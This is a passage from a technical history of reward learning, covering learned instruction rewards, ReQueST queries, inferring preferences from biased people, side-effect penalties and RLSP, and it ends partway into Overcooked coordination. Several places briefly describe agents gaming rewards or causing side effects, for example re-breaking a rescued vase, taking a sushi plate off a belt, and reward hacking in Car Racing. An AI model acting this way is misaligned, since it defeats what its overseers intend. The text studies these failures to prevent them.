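Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues had already tested the instruction idea when the agenda appeared. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), they trained agents to follow instructions such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks". A hand-programmed reward for that instruction would have to recognize an L in any position and orientation while ignoring blocks of other colors. They instead trained a reward model on images of finished arrangements, without demonstrating how to build them.

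The reward model $D(c, s)$ estimates the probability that state $s$ satisfies instruction $c$. Its positive examples are pairs of instructions and correct goal states $g$ from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The negative examples are states that the agent has recently reached, stored in a buffer $\mathcal{B}$. Training minimizes

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(c,s)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1 - D(c,s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(c,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D(c,g)\big],$$

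which pushes the probability up for the dataset's examples and down for the agent's states. The agent earns a reward whenever the probability for its current state is above 0.5.

This creates a problem as the agent improves, because the program also labels the agent's successes as failures. If the agent's states come to look just like the correct examples, the reward model can do no better than guess 50%, and the reward disappears. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by $D$ and discarded the highest-scoring ones, which were the most likely to be successes. Keeping only the lowest 25% as negative examples worked best. When they kept more, training started faster but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

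They tested the method in a 5×5 gridworld where the agent could pick up and move blocks of three shapes and three colors. The 990 instructions were in a formal language and described spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. With the learned reward, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9% when it was also trained to predict when rewards would come. Without that additional task, the true reward was harder to learn from than the learned reward, probably because the early reward model wrongly accepted many states, which gave the agent some reward before it could complete an instruction.

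The agent did equally well on instructions that the researchers had left out of training. But it needed around 130,000 examples to reach its best performance, and with 8,000 it reached about 60%.

In another experiment, the researchers made all red squares immovable after training, and success on instructions involving them fell from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and trained the policy further, which raised success to 69.3%. This partial recovery supports the agenda's claim that a learned model of what to achieve can remain useful after a change that breaks the policy for achieving it. Freezing the reward model did not cause the collapse seen in Atari, but this was a less severe test of the reward model because the goals looked the same as before.

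The L-shape belonged to a harder set of 36 instructions, which about 390 million states could satisfy. The researchers deliberately wrote no reward function for these. They trained on 100,000 examples and judged 200 final states by eye. The agent built the correct shape in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid but only 24% with eight, because blocks of the wrong color got in the way. A program generated all the examples, and none of the instructions were in natural language, so the experiment supports learning rewards for instructions but did not test how well people could supply the data.

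### Asking about behavior before it happens

Bahdanau's agent could safely make mistakes because nothing in the gridworld was dangerous. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives examples of harmful mistakes, such as a robot driving into a ditch or a program writing an embarrassing email to its user's boss. An agent that learns only from feedback on its own actions has to make such a mistake before anyone can tell it not to.

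Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tested a way around this. Their group included researchers from Berkeley and DeepMind, and they called the method ReQueST. It starts by training a simulator on recorded behavior. One part of the simulator generates starting states, and the other predicts what each action will lead to. The program then invents a trajectory $\tau$ to ask the user about by maximizing

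$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

Here $J(\tau)$ measures how useful the question is, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory according to the simulator, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. If $\lambda$ is very low, the user may see something meaningless, and if it is very high, she sees only ordinary behavior. She labels the invented behavior with rewards, the reward model trains on her labels, and the process repeats. The agent doesn't act in the real environment until this process is finished.

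The program uses four kinds of questions, each with its own version of $J$:

- Trajectories with uncertain rewards, on which several reward models disagree.
- Trajectories with high predicted rewards, which reveal behavior that the reward model overrates.
- Trajectories with low predicted rewards, which are likely to include unsafe behavior.
- Trajectories unlike those the user has already labeled.

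Asking the user about behavior with high predicted reward directly addresses the failure in Atari. In Montezuma's Revenge, a search for the behavior with the highest predicted reward might have produced the jump that misses the key, and the user could then have corrected the reward model before any agent learned to make that jump.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on recognizing handwritten digits, on a two-dimensional navigation task and on Car Racing, a video game in which the agent sees only images. Programs simulated the user. The reward model learned to detect unsafe states without the agent entering them, and the method corrected reward hacking before the agent was deployed. ReQueST's reward models also worked better than those from earlier methods when the agent started from different kinds of states than in training. It had no advantage when the starting states were the same, as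 would be expected if its benefit comes from covering situations that ordinary feedback misses.

The method depends on what the simulator can generate. If the recorded behavior contains nothing like a ditch, the simulator probably won't generate a clip of a robot driving into one, so the user can't label it. The agenda had already warned that invented videos of unfamiliar states might leave out important details or make no sense to people. These experiments didn't test that risk, because no person had to interpret the videos. *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) later reported that ReQueST worked in complex three-dimensional environments with feedback entirely from real people.

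## 2018–2019: Inferring rewards from people who make mistakes

What a person does depends both on what she wants and on how well she plans. Most of the learners described so far assumed that people's mistakes are random and that serious mistakes are rare. But many human mistakes follow a pattern. If a driver keeps going through a puddle because she never sees it, a learner that assumes random mistakes will infer, with more confidence after each trip, that she doesn't mind it.

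An obvious remedy is for the learner to infer how the person plans as well as what she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot determine both.

### One choice with three explanations

Suppose a person chooses an apple over a banana. She may prefer apples and choose rationally. She may prefer bananas but always pick what she likes least. Or she may not care about fruit and always take an apple out of habit. All three explanations predict the apple with certainty, so a learner that initially assigns a 90% probability to her preferring apples will still assign 90% after observing the same choice a thousand times.

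A forum post about the result, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this to having two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but in practice this doesn't matter, because either theory can be used to make predictions. In her case it does matter, because a robot that shops for her has to decide whether to buy apples or bananas.

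Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and $p$ is her planner, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. They assume the learner already knows her policy $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. A pair fits her policy if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function has a planner that makes the pair fit, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output $\pi$. The learner therefore can't rule out any reward function, even though it knows her whole policy.

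This is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell described. If people planned perfectly, a learner could narrow down the penalty for stepping in a puddle by observing them on maps where the detour around it gets longer and longer. If the learner doesn't know how people plan, it can attribute each new observation to a planning flaw.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The perverse explanation sounds far-fetched, so it seems natural to apply Occam's razor and prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, so none can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Three pairs come close to this minimum:

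- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the same reward function with a minus sign.
- A planner that always outputs $\pi$, and a reward of zero everywhere.

These extend the explanations of the fruit choice to her whole life. Under the first, she has never made a mistake, so she must have wanted to miss any train she missed.

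The true explanation of a person's behavior is probably longer than a program that only reproduces it, because the explanation has to separate preferences from biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A program that only reproduces those choices doesn't need to record how much of each price was bias. This part of the case is an informal argument because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

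Armstrong and Mindermann did prove that a robot can't use simplicity to distinguish the true explanation of a person's behavior from its exact opposite. The opposite explanation reverses the sign of the reward function and makes the planner work against it, which leaves the behavior unchanged and adds very little to the program's length. A robot that chose this explanation would try to bring about whatever the person likes least.

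Program length also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single symbol, but the designer would already have to know which explanation is true. Accounting for the program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

### What a learner has to assume

The learner needs assumptions about what people want or how well they plan, and it can't get these assumptions from behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. The Boltzmann-rational model is one, but it doesn't allow for systematic bias.

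Looking inside the planner might help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, either because she wants money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If her decisions came from a readable program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and called when it was above 50%, an observer could conclude that she wants money. But this assumes that the variable labeled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and human brains have no labeled variables.

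### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two assumptions in simulation. Their example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A learner with the wrong model of her bias might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

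They trained a neural network to plan the way the demonstrator does, instead of choosing a model of the bias by hand. The network takes in a map and a reward function and outputs the probability of each move in each square. They used a value iteration network, whose layers imitate a standard planning method that repeatedly calculates each square's value from its reward and its neighbors' values. Training can change this calculation, so the network can learn to make the same planning mistakes as a particular demonstrator.

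The network is differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how small changes to its weights or its inputs would change the predicted moves. The same prediction error can therefore train either the planner or the reward function:

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(w_i, r_i), \pi_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $w_i$ is a map, $r_i$ is its reward function, $\pi_i$ is the demonstrator's policy on that map, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the prediction fits. The program adjusts $\theta$ if the rewards are known and $r_i$ if the planner is known.

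Shah and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar maps. That isn't enough, because the learner could still reverse the signs of both the reward and the planner. They tried two ways to prevent this:

- **Known rewards.** The learner knows what the demonstrator wants on 7,000 maps and trains the planner on them. It then freezes the planner and infers the rewards on 1,000 other maps.
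- **Near-optimal demonstrator.** The learner knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator plans fairly well. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on 7,000 simulated maps. It then uses this planner to infer initial rewards for 8,000 maps from the demonstrator, and finally adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

The maps were random 14×14 gridworlds with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One simulated demonstrator was optimal, and the others had these biases:

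- Two discounted the future hyperbolically, like people who prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. The "naive" one headed for a large reward and gave in to a smaller one on the way. The "sophisticated" one foresaw the temptation and took a longer, riskier route around it.
- A myopic demonstrator planned only a few steps ahead and overlooked distant rewards.
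- An overconfident demonstrator underestimated the risk of slipping into a bad square, and an underconfident one took unnecessary detours.

Each of the six demonstrators also had a noisy version that made Boltzmann-distributed mistakes on top of any bias. As baselines, the researchers trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner and didn't adapt it to the demonstrator. They scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table shows averages over the demonstrators.

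| Demonstrators | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann-rational | Learn from known rewards | Learn from near-optimal start | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six without noise | 86.6 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 95.8 |
| Six with noise | 47.4 | 84.8 | 92.5 | 85.8 | 48.1 |
| All twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Both learned planners did better on average than either fixed assumption, mainly because they never failed badly. The assumption that the demonstrator was optimal worked about as well when there was no noise, even if the demonstrator was biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a robot can earn nearly the full reward by going there and staying. A learner can therefore do well on the test without getting most of the reward function right.

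The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, joint training earned 2.6% of the maximum reward.

To show how much the network's inaccuracy mattered, the last column gives results with an exact planner in its place, one that assumes a nearly optimal demonstrator. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for learning from known rewards and 88.5% for learning from a near-optimal start. Using a neural network therefore lowered the score by about ten points, which roughly cancelled the average gain of 9.8 or 6.7 points from learning the bias instead of assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

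Shah and colleagues went further, writing that the loss "dwarfed" the benefit. The noise-free results support them, since the exact planner beat both learned planners with every demonstrator, including the biased ones. With noisy demonstrators the exact planner usually did much worse, but they didn't report a fairer comparison with an exact planner that allowed for noise. The method also used thousands of complete policies, each giving the demonstrator's choices in every square of a map, far more than a real person could provide.

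### Mistaken beliefs about how things work

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, considered a narrower kind of mistake. They assumed that a person plans nearly optimally but has false beliefs about what her actions will do, like a driver who skids because she expects an icy road to behave like a dry one. In their model, she values an action by

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big],$$

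where $T$ gives the probabilities of the next state $s'$ and $V(s')$ is the value of being in that state. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real $T$ and searches for $R$. They began with tasks where they knew $R$ and searched for the $T$ that best explained the person's actions. They could then use this $T$ to infer her rewards on a new task.

One known task isn't enough to infer what the user thinks the buttons do, because anything she does to reach a single target is consistent with her thinking that every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used many targets. In some tests, they also assumed that she expects each button to have an effect that one of the buttons really has.

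They tested this on a 7×7 grid with a simulated user who had the buttons mixed up, so that pressing "left" might move her down. Standard inverse reinforcement learning couldn't recover her rewards until it used her inferred beliefs about the buttons. Inferring her beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than inferring the beliefs first, which the researchers connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. In another simulation, the user ignored inertia, as people often do when they judge how objects move, and the method recovered that belief.

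They also ran a study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. According to the method, their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. A program then worked out where each player expected a button press to take the craft and chose the action that would bring it closest to that point. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

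This is good evidence that the model was useful to real players, but weaker evidence that it had identified their beliefs, because the assistance also slowed the craft by 30%, which might have helped any player. The study tested only assistance, so the evidence that inferred beliefs improve reward inference comes from the simulated user.

### When irrational behavior reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the learner has the right model of the person's bias. In one of their examples, a driver is about to merge into traffic. A rational driver merges in the same way whether or not she cares about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake, so the learner can infer her preference from her mistake.

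The driving simulation had four possible reward functions. The learner inferred almost nothing from a driver who planned seven steps ahead, and its predictions were about as good as giving each function a 25% chance. Its predictions were better when the driver planned only three steps ahead, about as good as giving the true reward function a 50% chance.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in small random MDPs, where nearly every type of irrationality they tried was, at some strength, more informative about the reward than rational behavior. Even random mistakes can help, because a Boltzmann-rational person makes fewer of them when she cares more about the outcome.

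The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better. In some simulations, a learner that made this assumption did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial beliefs. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was often enough to do much better than that.

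These experiments used exact models of the bias, while Shah and colleagues trained planners that modeled it imperfectly. The experiments show how much a learner could gain from a good model of a person, but they don't show how to get such a model.

### Estimating how rational a person is

A simpler approach keeps the Boltzmann formula and estimates its rationality parameter $\beta$ from data. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a reward function to pursue and fitted $\beta$ to the results. They fitted it separately for each kind of feedback, because steering a slippery robot is harder than choosing the better of two routes.

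Overestimating $\beta$ was more harmful than underestimating it. In the puddle example, suppose the robot at first considers a 4-point penalty and no penalty equally likely, and the person drives through the puddle once by mistake. The odds that the puddle is harmless become about 7 to 1 with $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 to 1 with $\beta = 5$. Setting $\beta$ too low mostly makes the robot slower to draw conclusions.

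In simulations, a fitted $\beta$ also helped with some mistakes that weren't random. It improved reward inference from short-sighted demonstrators, though the results were often much worse than when the exact bias was known. It didn't help with demonstrators who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that the best kind of feedback depends on $\beta$. Demonstrations were more informative when people were highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when people were error-prone. A comparison offers only two options, so the robot can choose a pair for which either answer is useful, whereas a clumsy demonstration can reveal little. In a study with seven people, fitting $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.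 The gain was particularly large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request.

The Atari experiments with human comparisons implicitly set $\beta$ to 1. This does little harm when a reward model learns only from comparisons by equally careful annotators, because the network can compensate by scaling all its rewards up or down. It matters more if some annotators are more careful than others, or if the model also learns from demonstrations, because a single scale may not fit all the data.

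Neither fitting $\beta$ nor the Atari reward model's allowance for random answers addresses an error that annotators make consistently. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, annotators habitually marked down clips in which the character died. Ibarz and colleagues could recognize this as an error because they had the game's score. A learner with only the answers couldn't have told whether the annotators wanted the character to survive or had misjudged what would earn points.

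## 2019: Inferring preferences from the state of the environment

The learners described so far all need a person to do something, such as demonstrate a task, compare clips or write a reward function. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, pointed out that a robot has another source of evidence as soon as it starts up. People have already arranged the places they live to suit themselves, so the arrangement contains information about what they want.

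In the paper's main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. A vase stands on the shortest path, and she forgets to tell the robot not to break it. But Alice has been walking around this room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would have broken it. The robot can infer that she has been avoiding the vase. It learns little about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

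This evidence is most useful for preferences that designers forget to mention. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that people are so used to having these preferences satisfied that they leave them out. A robot waiter that earns a point for each dish it serves might track oil across clean furniture or knock over the wine cabinet in its hurry. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of a room with an elaborate house of cards in it. Most visitors have never seen one like it, but they are careful around it because somebody clearly worked hard to build it.

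### Penalties on change

Another way to protect the vase is to penalize the robot for changing things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this approach at DeepMind. Their robot receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - k\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the new state is from a baseline state $s'$, and $k$ sets the weight of the penalty.

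Choosing the baseline is difficult. If it is the state in which the robot started, the robot also loses points for changes it didn't cause. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry person, and this penalty makes the robot take the plate off the belt so that nobody eats it. The baseline could instead be the state that would exist if the robot had never acted. But if the robot's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt, it collects its reward and then puts the vase back to match the baseline, in which the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that step.

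They measured the size of a change by relative reachability:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(C(s'; x) - C(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $C(s; x)$ is how easily the robot can get from state $s$ to state $x$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the robot can get there and 0 if it can't. In a room with two vases, breaking one puts half of all states permanently out of reach, so the penalty is ½, and breaking both gives a penalty of ¾. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) groups this measure with attainable utility, which is based on how an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a set of other reward functions.

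Penalizing irreversible changes also discourages desirable ones. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette must outweigh the penalty for breaking them. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that a robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. They argue that doing nothing is often a good default only because people have already arranged their surroundings as they like them. A robot that knew what Alice wanted could avoid harmful changes and still make useful ones.

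### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning to a learner that sees only the last state of a demonstration. The robot observes a state $s_0$ and assumes that Alice has been acting for $T$ steps. Her reward in each state is $\theta^\top f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists features such as the number of broken vases and $\theta$ gives their weights.

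The first step is to assume that Alice is Boltzmann-rational, which gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid s, \theta)$ of each action she might have taken. Multiplying these probabilities along a possible past, together with the transition probabilities $\mathcal{T}$, gives the probability of that past. Since the robot didn't see what happened, it then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in $s_0$:

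$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T}, a_{-T}, \ldots, s_{-1}, a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)\, \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time it was equally easy to walk through the vase or around it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she chooses at random, and the chance that it is still intact is 1 in 32. If she cares enough to go around it 98% of the time, the chance is about 90%. An intact vase is therefore about 29 times more likely if she cares than if she doesn't. If she wanted it broken and went around only 2% of the time, the chance would be about 3 in a billion.

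The last step is to change $\theta$ so that the observed state becomes likelier. The direction of the change is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta),$$

where $\tau$ runs over the possible pasts. The second factor is the adjustment that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would make if it had watched Alice do $\tau$. The first is the probability that $\tau$ is what happened, given how the room looks now.

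When actions have no random effects, this becomes a comparison of feature totals. The program averages the totals over the pasts that lead to $s_0$, then subtracts the average over everything Alice might have done from the same start under the current weights. The vase never breaks in the pasts that end with it intact, but it breaks in some of the others, so the weight on broken vases goes down.

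With four possible moves at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences of moves. RLSP avoids listing them by working through the steps in order and storing, for each state, the probability of being there and a running total for the gradient. A prior keeps the weights close to zero unless the evidence supports other values.

### Combining the inferred and specified rewards

A robot that maximized only the inferred reward would usually stand still. RLSP assumes that $s_0$ is the result of Alice pursuing her goals, so the inferred reward is very likely to rate $s_0$ above everything else. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, his doctoral dissertation, calls this a "status quo bias". In the experiments, the robot therefore optimized a sum of the inferred reward and the one Alice specified:

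$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}.$$

The specified and inferred rewards can conflict. If Alice's room is messy and she asks the robot to clean it, the specified reward favors cleaning but the inferred one doesn't. Shah and Krasheninnikov call adding the two rewards a simple heuristic, and would prefer the robot to notice the conflict and ask her. They also suggest separating Alice's own task, such as walking to a black door, from her preferences about what to leave unchanged, and giving the robot only those preferences.

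In his dissertation, Shah proposes using the state of the environment to form the robot's initial belief in an assistance game. The robot then updates that belief as it interacts with Alice. This partly answers DeepMind's objection that somebody has to specify the prior for such a game, though the designer still has to choose the features.

### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small gridworlds where the specified reward left out part of the true reward. They compared it with three baselines. One robot followed only the specified reward, another also lost points for any difference from the features of $s_0$, and the third had a relative reachability penalty measured against doing nothing. In the results below, RLSP was given the state the environment was in when Alice started.

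| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for any deviation | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apple collection | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
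| Batteries, hard | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Far-away vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The toy train moves around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke it immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, since a preference about it wouldn't help explain $s_0$.

In the apple environment, the specified reward was zero everywhere. The basket had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples. RLSP inferred from this that she wanted apples in the basket, so the robot harvested more. A penalty can only discourage actions, so neither penalty could have produced this behavior. Shah and colleagues weren't sure the behavior was desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

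The battery environment tests whether a robot can recognize a side effect that Alice wants. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and one of the two original batteries is gone. The specified reward covers reaching the purple door and, in the easy version only, keeping the train running. Both penalties treat using a battery as damage, and in the hard version nothing in the specified reward outweighs them, so the robot leaves the battery alone and the train runs out of power.

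RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery. But it also inferred that she disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the evidence almost equally well. The mistake did no harm here, but a robot with the same reward function might throw batteries away in a house without a train.

RLSP failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. She had no reason to go near it, so the robot could infer almost nothing about whether she cared from finding it intact, and it broke the vase on the way to its goal. The penalties kept the robot from breaking the vase because they don't depend on where Alice has been.

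The researchers designed the environments to show the method's properties, including this weakness, so its success in five of six tests is not an estimate of how often it would work elsewhere.

### An unknown starting state and the wrong time span

A real robot usually wouldn't know what a room looked like before it arrived, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. The inferred preferences about vases and apples weakened, since Alice might have had fewer chances to break the vase and the basket might already have contained apples. The robot still behaved well in all the environments where it had succeeded before.

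When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also stopped breaking the far-away vase, because it considered more ways in which she could have broken it. For example, she might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route to the black door would then have gone through the vase. The change also corrected a small error. With a known start, the few plausible routes mostly crossed carpets, so RLSP had inferred that Alice slightly liked walking on them.

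The robot also has to assume a value for $T$, the number of steps Alice has been acting. If $T$ is too small, nearly any reward function could explain her one or two actions, so the robot learns little. If $T$ is too large, the robot still tends to infer correctly what it shouldn't do. In the example with the two routes, someone who doesn't care about the vase has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving it intact after 20 crossings.

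Overestimating $T$ does hurt performance when the robot has to infer tasks. If the robot thinks Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will infer that she didn't want them much. In the battery environment, the only explanation for $s_0$ would be that she waited until the 98th step to put a battery in the train, which fits no reward function well. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have with the specified reward alone.

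### What the method assumes

These results depend on the robot having an exact model of how its world works. It can treat an intact vase as evidence of Alice's preferences only if the model includes the fact that vases break and stay broken. If the model left out that dust settles by itself, the robot might infer from a dusty vase that Alice had worked to make it dusty. Shah and colleagues also chose the features by hand and used worlds small enough for a program to list every state. They acknowledged that these assumptions were unrealistic and presented the environments as a proof of concept, and nobody tested the method on a room a real person had arranged.

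The formula also assumes that Alice has finished acting by $s_0$, so a robot that arrives while she is cooking may infer that she wanted the flour left on the counter. Some preferences leave no evidence of human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, for instance, but they didn't put it there, so RLSP wouldn't infer that they want it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gave a different formula for the same evidence. It treated many kinds of feedback, including comparisons, demonstrations and proxy rewards, as Boltzmann-rational choices from a set of options. When the feedback is the state of a room, the options are all the states the room could be in, and the value of each is the average reward of the pasts that lead to it. The robot can then combine this evidence with other kinds by multiplying the probabilities.

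But unlike RLSP, their formula doesn't account for how easily a state comes about by accident, because averaging removes the number of pasts that lead to each state. A dusty vase would count as some evidence that Alice likes dust even if almost everything she could have done would have left it dusty.

### Deep RLSP

Lindner and Shah describe Deep RLSP, a later version for environments with too many states to list. By then Shah had joined DeepMind's safety team, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021).

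Deep RLSP replaces the hand-made features with learned ones. A neural network compresses each state into a short list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the state, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The program also samples likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. One network predicts which action led to a given state, and another predicts the state before that action. By alternating between the two, the program can work backwards from $s_0$ for any number of steps.

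Each update to the reward then takes three steps:

1. The program simulates backwards from $s_0$ to estimate what must have happened.
2. It simulates forwards to see what an agent trained on the current reward would do.
3. It raises the reward for features that appear in the backward runs and lowers it for those in the forward runs.

The program then retrains the agent on the new reward and repeats the process until the two kinds of runs agree. The data for the initial training came from an agent moving at random, so no person had to supply any. The program had a simulator for the forward runs, so it didn't need to learn that part of how the world works.

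Lindner and Shah tested the method in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot tasks. They used the true reward to train agents to move forward, took a single state from the behavior of each, and gave only that state to Deep RLSP. The two robots they mainly tested, a two-legged "Cheetah" and a one-legged "Hopper", both learned to move forward, though not as well as agents trained on the true reward. Each state included the speed of the joints as well as their positions, which made the task easier.

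Lindner and Shah also tried behaviors that are hard to describe with a reward function. Deep RLSP learned a rough version of balancing from a single state of a Cheetah balancing on its front leg, although the head sometimes touched the ground. They judged this from videos, since they had no true reward to measure. They contrast the method with learning from comparisons, where a person had to answer 750 questions to make the Cheetah run. But this contrast is too favorable to Deep RLSP, because another agent had already learned the skill that produced the state.

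In the new experiments, the agent that produced $s_0$ had the same body as the one learning from it, so the learner could copy the inferred behavior. A household robot would instead have to do its own task while respecting what Alice wants, as in the vase experiment. Lindner and Shah considered the method promising for such safety constraints but didn't test it on them. They also expected their simple ways of learning features and backward models to fail in much larger environments.

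### Unstated preferences and language

Later work has tried to infer unstated preferences and express them in words. *PREDICT* (2024) describes a system that observes a user's actions, infers a description of her preferences in ordinary language, and revises it until the behavior it leads to closely matches hers. The system works in a gridworld and on writing tasks. Its loop of guessing, simulating and comparing resembles RLSP, but it compares the simulation with the user's actions, so it needs to observe them.

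Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the Unspoken*, built a test with 290 preferences about household tasks. An agent told to "prepare an apple" must infer from a few earlier demonstrations whether this person wants it washed or cut and where to put it. Preferences written as rules transferred to unfamiliar rooms, but direct imitation did not. This supports the old argument for inferring what people want instead of copying what they do, although the agent again learns from behavior and not from the state of the room.

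The text used to train language models is a closer parallel to Alice's room, since people wrote and kept it for their own reasons before anyone trained a model on it. But a model trained to predict the next word fits the text directly, without simulating how the text came about or inferring a reward function for the people who wrote it.

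## 2019: Cooperating with people in Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) studied a problem in which the agent knows the reward from the start, unlike the robot in Alice's house, which had to work out what Alice wanted. An agent and a person make soup together in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and each soup they serve earns both of them 20 points. The agent has to learn how its partner behaves, for example which way she will walk around a counter or whether she is about to fetch an onion or a plate.

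The usual way to train an agent for a two-player game is self-play, in which it practices with copies of itself. Self-play produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft, even though the programs had never played a human during training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that this worked only because those games are competitive.

### Opponents' mistakes and partners' mistakes

They illustrated the difference with two small game trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends.

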